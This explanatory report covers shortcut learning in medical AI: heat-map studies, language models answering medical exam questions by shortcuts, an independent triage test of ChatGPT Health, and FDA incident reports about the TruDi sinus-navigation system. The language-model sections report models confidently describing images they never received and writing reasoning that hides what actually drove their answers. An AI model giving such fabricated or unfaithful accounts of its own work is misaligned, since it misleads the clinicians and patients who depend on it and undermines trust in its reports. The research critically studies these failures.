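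The third row shows the case where an investigator has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave no sign of the fault in this case. Their results support this well for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely differed between the two models. For the other three methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar, so those maps did change. The researchers tested separately, with 200 people, whether anyone would have understood the change.

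Participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw explanations with the predictions, and some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
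|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps were less enthusiastic about the faulty model than people who saw no explanation, but they did not reject it. Participants rejected it only when they had both a warning and a method that measures how much a concept, such as stripes, affects the prediction. That method requires someone to name the concept first.

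*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes a more optimistic argument that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on the same scale. A high score would show that an explanation contains information about the shortcut, but the people in the 2022 experiment had some of that information and mostly did not act on it.

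### What clinicians did with the heat maps

In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the same thing with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each saw nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 participants saw the AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-rays.

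Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the team had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Most of the figures below come from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The figure for the biased model with explanations comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

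| Help given to the clinician | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 73% |
| Sound model | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Sound model with explanation | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased model with explanation | about −9 | about 64% |

Clinicians' performance fell by 11 points when they used the biased model. Seeing the model's explanations reduced that loss by about two points, so they still did much worse than with no AI.

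These heat maps were accurate. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted signs such as low bone density, well away from the lungs, which should have alerted anyone looking for pneumonia. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The participants were judging written cases rather than treating patients, and the biased models were cruder than most real ones. A subtler fault would presumably be harder to notice, since the heat map might highlight only areas inside the lungs.

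Heat maps have added little in other experiments, even with sound models. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

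In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI predictions raised clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, but it did increase clinicians' trust and confidence. This is worrying because doctors who trust a model more are less likely to overrule it when it is wrong.

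### Whether to demand explanations or validation

According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, had argued against relying on this.

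They argued that a highlighted region does not explain why a model reached its answer. A person has to infer the reason, and people tend to assume that the model used the same evidence they would have used. An explanation can therefore reassure a doctor about a wrong answer. Because no available method reliably explains a decision about an individual patient, they opposed requiring explanations from clinical models. They instead recommended thorough internal and external validation, which directly measures whether a model works. Doctors already accept some drugs because trials show that they help, even though nobody fully understands how.

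Jabbour's results, published two years later, fit this argument well. The asthma case is the best reason to doubt that validation is enough. The pneumonia model would have passed a test on past patients at any hospital that gave asthma patients intensive care. The project's researchers found the problem by reading a rule. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice might also have revealed it, but only through the deaths of patients sent home on that advice.

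This is a strong argument for readable models where the inputs are a few dozen items from a patient's record, especially as Caruana and colleagues lost no accuracy by using one. The argument applies less to X-rays and photographs. A saliency map describes an opaque model from the outside, so it doesn't let an auditor delete a faulty term the way a doctor can delete the asthma graph.

Saliency maps can still be useful to developers. They highlighted the metal token in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the ink beside the moles in Winkler's study, and text and arrows in the COVID-19 detectors. A developer can look at hundreds of maps, notice that many highlight an unexpected area, and test the suspicion by altering the images. A doctor with one map for one patient can't do this. In Winkler's study, the evidence came from the paired test, and the heat map was only a clue.

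There is therefore little evidence for requiring a heat map next to every prediction. Giving auditors enough access to a model to change its inputs and observe the results would be more useful, and it would not depend on anyone's ability to interpret a heat map.

### Newer methods for locating shortcuts

Recent methods try to replace inspecting individual maps with computing statistics over a whole dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes one called OSCAR. It compares three networks: the model under test; a baseline trained on data in which a suspected attribute, such as sex, is unrelated to the diagnosis; and a network trained to predict that attribute.

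For every test image, OSCAR divides each network's saliency map into regions and ranks them by importance. It then takes the median rank of each region over all the images. If the model under test relies on the patient's sex, its ranking should resemble that of the network that predicts sex. A constructed example with four regions shows the idea:

| Region | Baseline | Model under test | Network that predicts sex |
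|---|---|---|---|
| Base of the lungs | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Top of the lungs | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Heart | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Chest wall | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The tested model's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with that of the network that predicts sex and −0.8 with that of the baseline, which suggests a shortcut, probably in the chest wall. Real images have many more regions, and a permutation test shows whether the similarity could be due to chance.

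Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. They report that its results were stable when they repeated the training, and that the correlations reflected how strongly the attribute and the diagnosis were linked in the training data. Reducing the influence of the regions it identified also narrowed the gap between the worst-served group and the others. This improves on inspecting maps one at a time, because people can't see most signs of sex in a brain scan and so would not recognise the shortcut on a map.

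However, OSCAR can only test for an attribute that someone already suspects. It needs training images labeled for that attribute and enough data to train a balanced baseline. Any weakness in the saliency method that produces the maps also affects its results. The counterfactual images that DeGrave and colleagues used on skin classifiers do not require anyone to name an attribute in advance.

Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them into one summary, which determines the diagnosis. In *Beyond Classification* (2026), Bai, Xu and colleagues examined a transformer that classified breast ultrasound images. It could predict the diagnosis reliably even when the patches most similar to its summary lay outside the lesion. A ResNet-50, an older type of network, tended to focus on the lesion itself.

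Bai and colleagues call this "spatial collapse" and attribute it to shortcuts in the background. They report that three kinds of additional training moved the model's focus towards lesions, and that training on images paired with text worked best. But training with text does not always prevent shortcuts, as Sourget's tests with chest drains showed.

The finding of spatial collapse is also uncertain. Patches in a transformer exchange information at every layer, so a patch of background may carry information that came from the lesion. A map can then highlight the wrong place even when the model is using the right evidence. Covering the lesion and measuring how much the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test.

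## Medical language models that answer correctly for the wrong reasons

A heat map shows which part of an image mattered to a model, but the doctor has to guess why. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can explain their answers in words. Developers train them to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, then to answer questions, and many also accept images. They now answer most medical exam questions correctly, usually with a sensible explanation. But when researchers altered the questions, they found that some correct answers did not depend on the medical evidence, and that the explanations did not reliably show what the answers did depend on.

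### How a model can pass an exam without the medicine

Developers usually test medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions, many from licensing exams for doctors. A typical question describes a patient, asks for the diagnosis or the next step, and lists four or five options. Scores are close to the maximum. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical exam.

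A model can answer a medical exam question correctly without working out what is wrong with the patient. The question and its answer may have been in the model's training data, since many exam questions are on the internet. The model may also have learned that certain phrases usually go with certain answers. The options can contain clues too, for example if the question writers tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. New questions from the same writers would rule out memorisation, but they would probably be phrased in similar ways, so a model could still score well by using a shortcut.

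### Taking away the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for this by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". In their published example, the original answer was "Reassurance". A constructed question of the same kind shows what the change does:

A four-year-old wakes up screaming an hour after falling asleep and remembers nothing in the morning. The child is growing normally, and the doctor finds nothing wrong on examination. What should the doctor do next?

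| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| A | Record the child's brain waves | Record the child's brain waves |
| B | Prescribe a sedative | Prescribe a sedative |
| C | Reassure the parents | None of the other answers |
| D | Order a brain scan | Order a brain scan |

The child has night terrors, which are alarming but harmless, so C is correct in both versions. A model could get the original right because reassurance is often the answer to exam questions about healthy children with frightening symptoms. In the altered version, reassurance is no longer an option, and the model has to judge that the child needs neither tests nor drugs. If it instead picks the option most strongly associated with the description, it may choose A, because seizures can also happen at night.

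Bedi and colleagues altered 100 items from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was now correct. They told every model to reason step by step.

| Model | Correct of 68, original | Correct of 68, altered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 58 to 63 | 33 to 42 |
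| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

The third row is a range because the paper's text and table disagree about which of those models lost most.

Every model did worse on the altered questions, which suggests that some of the original answers came from recognising a familiar option. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because rejecting every listed treatment is a different task from choosing the best one. A student who has learned that "none of the above" is rarely correct might also make mistakes. The study did not test doctors on the altered questions, so it can't show how much of the drop is specific to the models.

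Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models designed to reason at length before answering. Most newer models also work this way, so they may do better. Nobody appears to have published the same test on 2026 models, and the 2025 scores may not reflect how they perform.

### Answering questions about an image that isn't there

Some exam questions include an X-ray, a skin photograph or a microscope slide. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from two sets of questions, one from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and one from *JAMA*, and asked the models to answer anyway. Each table cell gives accuracy with the image, then without it.

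| Model | NEJM (743 questions) | JAMA (1,141 questions) | NEJM questions that need the image (175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9%, 67.6% | 86.6%, 82.9% | 66.3%, 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0%, 65.0% | 84.8%, 74.9% | 67.4%, 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9%, 67.0% | 84.8%, 82.7% | 61.7%, 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9%, 37.3% | 69.9%, 68.9% | 46.3%, 3.4% |

The first two columns are better evidence of a fault in the test than of a fault in the models. The text often describes the patient's symptoms and history, and a good doctor could sometimes make the diagnosis from those alone. But someone who saw a score of 87% on the JAMA questions might assume that the model could read medical images.

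The last column is more worrying. Clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer these 175 questions without the image, and many were little more than requests for a diagnosis. Random guessing among five options would get 20% right, or 35 questions. Without the images, GPT-5 got 37.7% right, or 66 questions. GPT-4o scored below chance because it often refused to answer without the image, which is what a doctor would want.

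To find out how GPT-5 beat chance on image questions without seeing the images, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell as more options were replaced, reaching chance (20%) when all four wrong options were new. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, since the unrelated options were easy to rule out. So the model's success without images depended on the original set of options. It may have memorized the set from its training data, or inferred the right answer from the wrong options around it.

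Their other results are less clear. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's text-only accuracy by 5.7 points, which they attribute to the model relying on answer order. But that drop amounts to only ten questions, and when GPT-5 also had the image, it answered eight more questions correctly after shuffling, so both changes may be noise.

In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They see this as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers, although they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. The result is also partly reassuring, because if GPT-5 had ignored the images, it would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero.

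### Image tests in 2026

Several groups have since tested newer models on medical questions with the images removed, and the models still do well. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six sets of questions, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and the medical sets were among the easiest to answer this way.

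*MedQA-MM* (2026) separates the sources of information further, using 7,706 questions from six datasets. The percentages below combine its reported baseline and gains.

| What the model received | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options only | 32.1% | 25.8% | 18.6% |
| Options and image | 52.3% | 29.0% | 32.2% |
| Options and question text | 61.6% | 40.1% | 43.9% |
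| Everything | 73.3% | 44.1% | 48.0% |

GPT-5.4 kept 84% of its accuracy without the image. With the image, it scored 20 points higher than with the options alone, compared with a 3-point gain for its smaller version. This is a sign of real progress in reading images, but the usual total score would not have distinguished that progress from skill with text. A small model given only the questions and options scored 53.75%, higher than GPT-5.4-nano or MedGemma scored when given the images as well.

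Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large collection about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. A held-out test from the same collection rewards a model for learning the habits of the people or software that wrote the questions, just as a pneumonia detector can score well by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

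How well models answer questions about medical images without seeing the image varies a lot between tests. *PathoJev* (2026) describes two models for answering questions about pathology slides. On a question set called PathVQA, the larger model scored 95.1% with the image and 86.2% without it. The smaller one fell from 94.6% to 62.1% on the same questions. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that models generally did better on Polish medical exams without the image than without the question text.

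Test designers can prevent models from using the text as a shortcut. The PathoJev developers paired slides for which the same written statement was true in one case and false in the other. Because the wording is identical, a model has to use the slide to tell the cases apart. On these pairs, the two models had AUROCs of about 0.73, while a text-only model had 0.51, hardly better than chance. The 0.73 is far less impressive than 95% on PathVQA, but it is a closer measure of the ability to read a slide.

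GPT-4o often refused to answer when an image was missing, but newer models tend to answer as if they had seen one, so this weakness may have worsened. Asadi and colleagues asked models about images they had not supplied, in 20 subject areas, without any special instructions. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With instructions of the kind that testers commonly add, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

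These invented images tended to show disease. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing scans and photographs, its most common diagnoses included heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the model could still diagnose melanoma.

A later test suggests that models still often fail to mention when an image is missing, though it covers science in general rather than medicine. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) removed the images from 1,116 questions and gave the questions to models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Only 9.2% of the responses explicitly mentioned that a necessary image was missing.

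### The same patient in different words

A patient's message can also vary in ways that should not change the medical advice. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) describes 800 cases built to test the effect of such variations. Its developers took patient messages and case descriptions and used a program to swap or remove the patient's gender, make the patient sound unsure, or add colourful language. They first left out conditions that depend on sex, such as ovarian cancer, so that changing the gender would not alter the correct advice.

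*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares how clinicians and five language models respond to changes in a case, such as the patient's gender or the tone of the writing. The clinicians' decisions changed little with gender and somewhat more with tone, and the models' decisions changed more than the clinicians' did. GPT-4o's accuracy in deciding whether a patient needed a visit was 95.3% on the ordinary cases and 73.6% on those with colourful language. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, differed by only 2.4 points on average when the tone changed.

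This comparison is weaker than the paired test of ink on moles, in which Winkler's team photographed the same lesions twice. The altered messages came from only some of the sources used for the ordinary cases, so part of GPT-4o's 22-point difference may reflect differences between the patients. GPT-4o is also an old model.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score on the study's own scale by 39%, the largest such drop among the four leading models tested. GPT-5 also abandoned a correct judgment in 5 of 40 cases when the researchers introduced a contradiction, while Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max did not. But all four models remained good at recognising which patients were most urgent. At least one newer model is therefore still sensitive to wording, and this seems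 to affect some tasks much more than others.

Real patients vary their wording without meaning to. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, describes an Oxford study in which members of the public used chatbots to deal with invented medical problems. Only 43% chose the right next step. Two people described the same life-threatening headache. One called it the worst they had ever had, and the chatbot sent them to the emergency department. The other did not, and the chatbot told them to take aspirin and stay at home. A doctor would have asked how bad the headache was. The error came from the conversation as much as from the model's medical knowledge, and an exam question would not have revealed it because exam questions include all the relevant facts.

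### An independent test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it judged urgency. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used 60 written cases in 16 versions each, 960 in all. The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether somebody had played down the symptoms or raised a false alarm. Three physicians had decided in advance how urgent each case was. The chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

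In cases with a single correct answer, the chatbot did best with patients of intermediate urgency. It was right for 93.0% of those who needed to see a doctor within weeks. But it recommended a doctor's visit for 83 of 128 patients who could have stayed at home, and told 33 of 64 emergency patients (51.6%) that they could wait a day or two.

Reassurance from a friend or relative also affected recommendations in cases where two levels of urgency were both acceptable. Statements like "My friend said it's nothing serious", together with the false alarms, raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race and sex had no statistically significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one.

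ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a suicide helpline when a patient describes suicidal thoughts. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case that described only the symptoms and in none of the 16 that also included normal laboratory results, even though normal results do not make a suicidal patient safer. Across 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did.

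OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. According to NBC News' *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*, a spokesperson said the company had designed the product for follow-up questions, not for a single reply to a written case. The spokesperson added that only a limited number of people had access and that OpenAI was still improving the product's safety before a wider release.

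### How much of the result came from the test

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that the 51.6% rests on only four cases. These are an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a buildup of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin), each with and without test results. The chatbot dangerously underestimated 28 of 32 asthma presentations but only 5 of 32 diabetic ones. In Ramaswamy's additional test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such error in 128 responses.

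The required answer format may also have mattered. Ramaswamy's prompt required the chatbot to pick one of four letters without asking questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 60 cases in four formats.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
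| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The models looked worse when they could answer freely, so forcing them to choose a letter did not cause the failures here. But when they wrote freely about the rewritten emergencies, every answer scored as not urgent enough advised the patient to see a doctor the same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the symptoms returned. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then had to convert each answer into a letter, and they chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who checked two of these answers considered them safe.

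This is good evidence that a single under-triage rate depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT Health does not under-triage patients, because the team tested other models through a programming interface and ran only one of the 16 versions of each case. The models also generated new answers for each format, so their advice may have changed along with the scoring. The asthma result held up in part. In every format, most answers to the asthma case without test results recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. The physician on Fraile Navarro's team did not accept, on medical grounds, that this patient, who could still speak in full sentences after using an inhaler four times, had to go there immediately.

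The answer format also cannot explain the missing helpline banner, because the prompt required the same kind of answer with or without laboratory results. Yet the banner appeared in every response in one group and in none in the other. This paired test gave a clear result and deserves more attention than the 51.6%.

Other tests of chatbots give mixed results. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete response to a crisis in 12 of 30 cases, and Gemini and Doubao did so less often. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts* found that 88% of errors were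 on the side of caution. With an ordinary prompt, the models in that study always recognised the two emergencies but correctly identified only 13.4% of the cases that people could have treated at home. Chatbots therefore seem to often send people to a doctor unnecessarily, while the rate of missed emergencies depends a great deal on which emergencies the researchers include.

Ramaswamy's team tested the product in its first week, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, and OpenAI has changed its models since. OpenAI claims that its free model now performs about as well as its best models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). In July, it announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). No independent group seems to have repeated the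 January test on the current product, so it is unknown whether the helpline banner now appears when it should.

### Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

Ramaswamy and colleagues treated ChatGPT Health's explanations as evidence of how it had failed. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health wrote that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then countered that the patient was still speaking in full sentences. The researchers concluded that it had seen the warning sign and explained it away. They may be right, but a model can also write a plausible explanation for an answer it reached another way.

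Experiments with missing images show that a model can answer correctly without the evidence it claims to have used. Models that had received no image still described one, and Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between those descriptions and descriptions of real images. The models often used clues in the text to choose an answer, then described an image that would have justified it, without mentioning the clues. Even including the dataset's name in the prompt raised their accuracy. A doctor who read the reasoning would have thought the model had examined a scan.

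A more general way to check written reasoning is to change a relevant fact. Suppose a question describes a patient with an infection, and a researcher adds that the patient has severe kidney disease. Kidney disease affects the choice and dose of many drugs, so careful reasoning about treatment should mention it, even if the original answer is still acceptable. If the reasoning never mentions it, the model probably did not use the new fact.

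*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) applied this kind of test to 14 models, using 200 questions from each of four medical collections. After 72.9% of the clinically meaningful changes, the reasoning did not reflect the new evidence and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed these cases and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The fault was therefore mostly in the explanations, which left out facts that a careful doctor would have addressed.

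The study also introduced errors into the models' reasoning and checked whether their final answers got worse. The median change in accuracy was about zero. If the answers had followed from the reasoning, these errors should have led to more wrong answers. The models may have settled on an answer from the question alone, or they may have noticed the errors and worked around them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not improve accuracy over asking for the answer directly. Gu and colleagues had found much the same in 2025 on about 100 image questions, where asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini.

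These averages cover a varied group of models, including small open ones. Two models in the group, Meditron-7B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, ignored far fewer of the changes. The study reports a similar pattern across model sizes and prices, but that does not establish how the newest commercial models behave.

ChatGPT Health's answers about diabetic ketoacidosis show why a single explanation is hard to judge. In the version with laboratory results, it underestimated the urgency for one of eight White patients and four of eight Black patients. It called the potassium and creatinine results reassuring for one Black patient, and warned that the condition can progress quickly for one White patient. Both sound like medical reasons, but the laboratory results were the same for all 16 patients, so the results cannot explain why it sent some to the emergency department and told others they could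 wait. Race may not explain it either, because a gap of three patients could easily be due to chance. To find out, the researchers would have had to send each version many times and compare how often the answer changed.

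## Surgical navigation, recalls and the limits of incident reports

Most of the faults described so far came to light when researchers tested a system. Regulators depend more on manufacturers, hospitals and patients to report when a device goes wrong. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, examines such reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices.

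The most serious reports concerned the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had been selling TruDi for about three years when it announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. Until then, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

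Most of the injuries allegedly happened after TruDi gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, through the nose. A surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. One suit claims that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon in June 2022. The other concerns an operation by the same surgeon in May 2023. It claims that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool" and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order kept it from seeing the supporting material. The 80% figure also means little unless we know what the company was measuring.

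Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any injury. It said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. The FDA similarly warns that incident reports often lack detail and can't establish blame on their own, and that several may describe the same incident.

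Both suits were still in progress when Reuters published its investigation. A law firm has since advertised for other TruDi patients, in Morgan & Morgan's *Dealing With a Botched Sinus Surgery?*

### What the TruDi counts leave out

The length of the two periods explains little of the increase. Eight reports in about three years is 2.7 a year, and 100 in about four years is 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. But the number of reports depends on how many operations surgeons perform with the device, how often it goes wrong and how many of those faults somebody reports. These constructed figures show three ways to get a ninefold increase:

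| | Operations a year | Faults per 100 operations | Share of faults reported | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3,000 | 1 | 10% | 3 |
| After, with more operations | 27,000 | 1 | 10% | 27 |
| After, with a less reliable device | 3,000 | 9 | 10% | 27 |
| After, with more reporting | 3,000 | 1 | 90% | 27 |

Smaller changes can also combine. If surgeons used the device three times as often and hospitals reported three times as large a share of its faults, the FDA would again receive 27 reports a year, even though the device was no less reliable than before.

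Reuters gives no figures for the number of operations. Reporting habits may well have changed. When Acclarent recalled some TruDi software in September 2023, it asked hospitals to report any adverse reactions or quality problems to the company, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023). Publicity about injuries and lawsuits could also have increased reporting. Better reporting is less likely to explain the strokes, because hospitals presumably report strokes more consistently than minor malfunctions, but a large increase in operations could explain them.

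The counts also cover the whole device, not just its AI. TruDi had shown instruments incorrectly before Acclarent added machine learning, as a recall listed by RegDataLab (2020), a website that republishes FDA records, makes clear. Acclarent and Integra have recalled TruDi equipment at least five times, always for a problem with accuracy:

| Recall began | Equipment | Fault | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
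| March 2019 | 14 suction instruments | Calibration error, so the display showed the tip's orientation incorrectly | RegDataLab |
| November 2021 | 1,543 suction instruments | Calibration error, with a risk of damage to the carotid artery or optic nerve | RegDataLab (2021) |
| September 2023 | 141 navigation systems, when used with a certain curette (a scraping tool) | Display showed the tip in the wrong place | FDA |
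| July 2024 | 265 suction instruments | Calibration error, so the display could show the tip in the wrong place | RegDataLab (2024) |
| October 2025 | 1,198 adapters | Possible inaccuracy with certain patient trackers | RegDataLab (2025) |

Three of the recalls were for badly calibrated instruments, a problem with no obvious connection to AI. The September 2023 recall is the best evidence that new software made TruDi less safe. Hospitals had to stop using the curette with the system until they installed a newer version of the software. The FDA attributed the fault to a "Software Design Change", which may not have involved the AI.

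According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates "the shortest, valid path" between two points that the surgeon picks. Tracking the tip of an instrument is a different task, and a badly calibrated instrument would appear in the wrong place even if the AI worked perfectly. The AI could still have contributed, for example by mislabelling the anatomy near the instrument, and the update that added the AI could have caused a fault elsewhere in the software. Engineers cannot tell from the number of incident reports whether either happened, but they could investigate by running the same case with the AI features on and off, or by comparing the instrument's displayed position with its true one in a model of a head.

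### Clearance by comparison with an older device

Nearly all AI devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show the FDA that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Broadly, the two must have the same purpose, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety question. The predicate may itself have been cleared this way, so a chain of comparisons can run from a current product back to one sold before May 1976, when Congress passed the law behind this system.

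TruDi followed this route. The FDA cleared the system in January 2020 as equivalent to earlier devices (FDA, 2020). It cleared version 3 in July 2023, 28 days after receiving the application (*K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*, 2023). Two months later, Acclarent recalled an older version of the software, which the FDA lists under the 2020 clearance. That clearance came more than a year before Acclarent announced the AI. Manufacturers can update a cleared device without a new application if they judge that the change won't significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. These records don't make clear whether the FDA reviewed the AI features separately.

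Reuters notes that FDA rules don't require manufacturers to test most AI devices on patients. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that manufacturers instead cite earlier devices that had no AI. A device without machine learning can't have learned a shortcut, and it can't lose accuracy because its training images came from a different hospital. Showing that a new product does the same job as an older one therefore gives little information about the faults most specific to AI.

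Many manufacturers test their products on patients or on patients' past data. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 and found a clinical performance study for 505, no study for 218, and no information either way for 180. A reported study may still be hard to assess. Of 13 devices that had such a study and were later recalled by their manufacturers, only four came with details of the study's design, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

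### Which errors lead to a report

After the FDA clears a device, it collects reports of problems in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers have to report certain problems, and doctors, nurses and others can report them voluntarily. A problem gets reported only if someone notices that something went wrong and connects it with the device.

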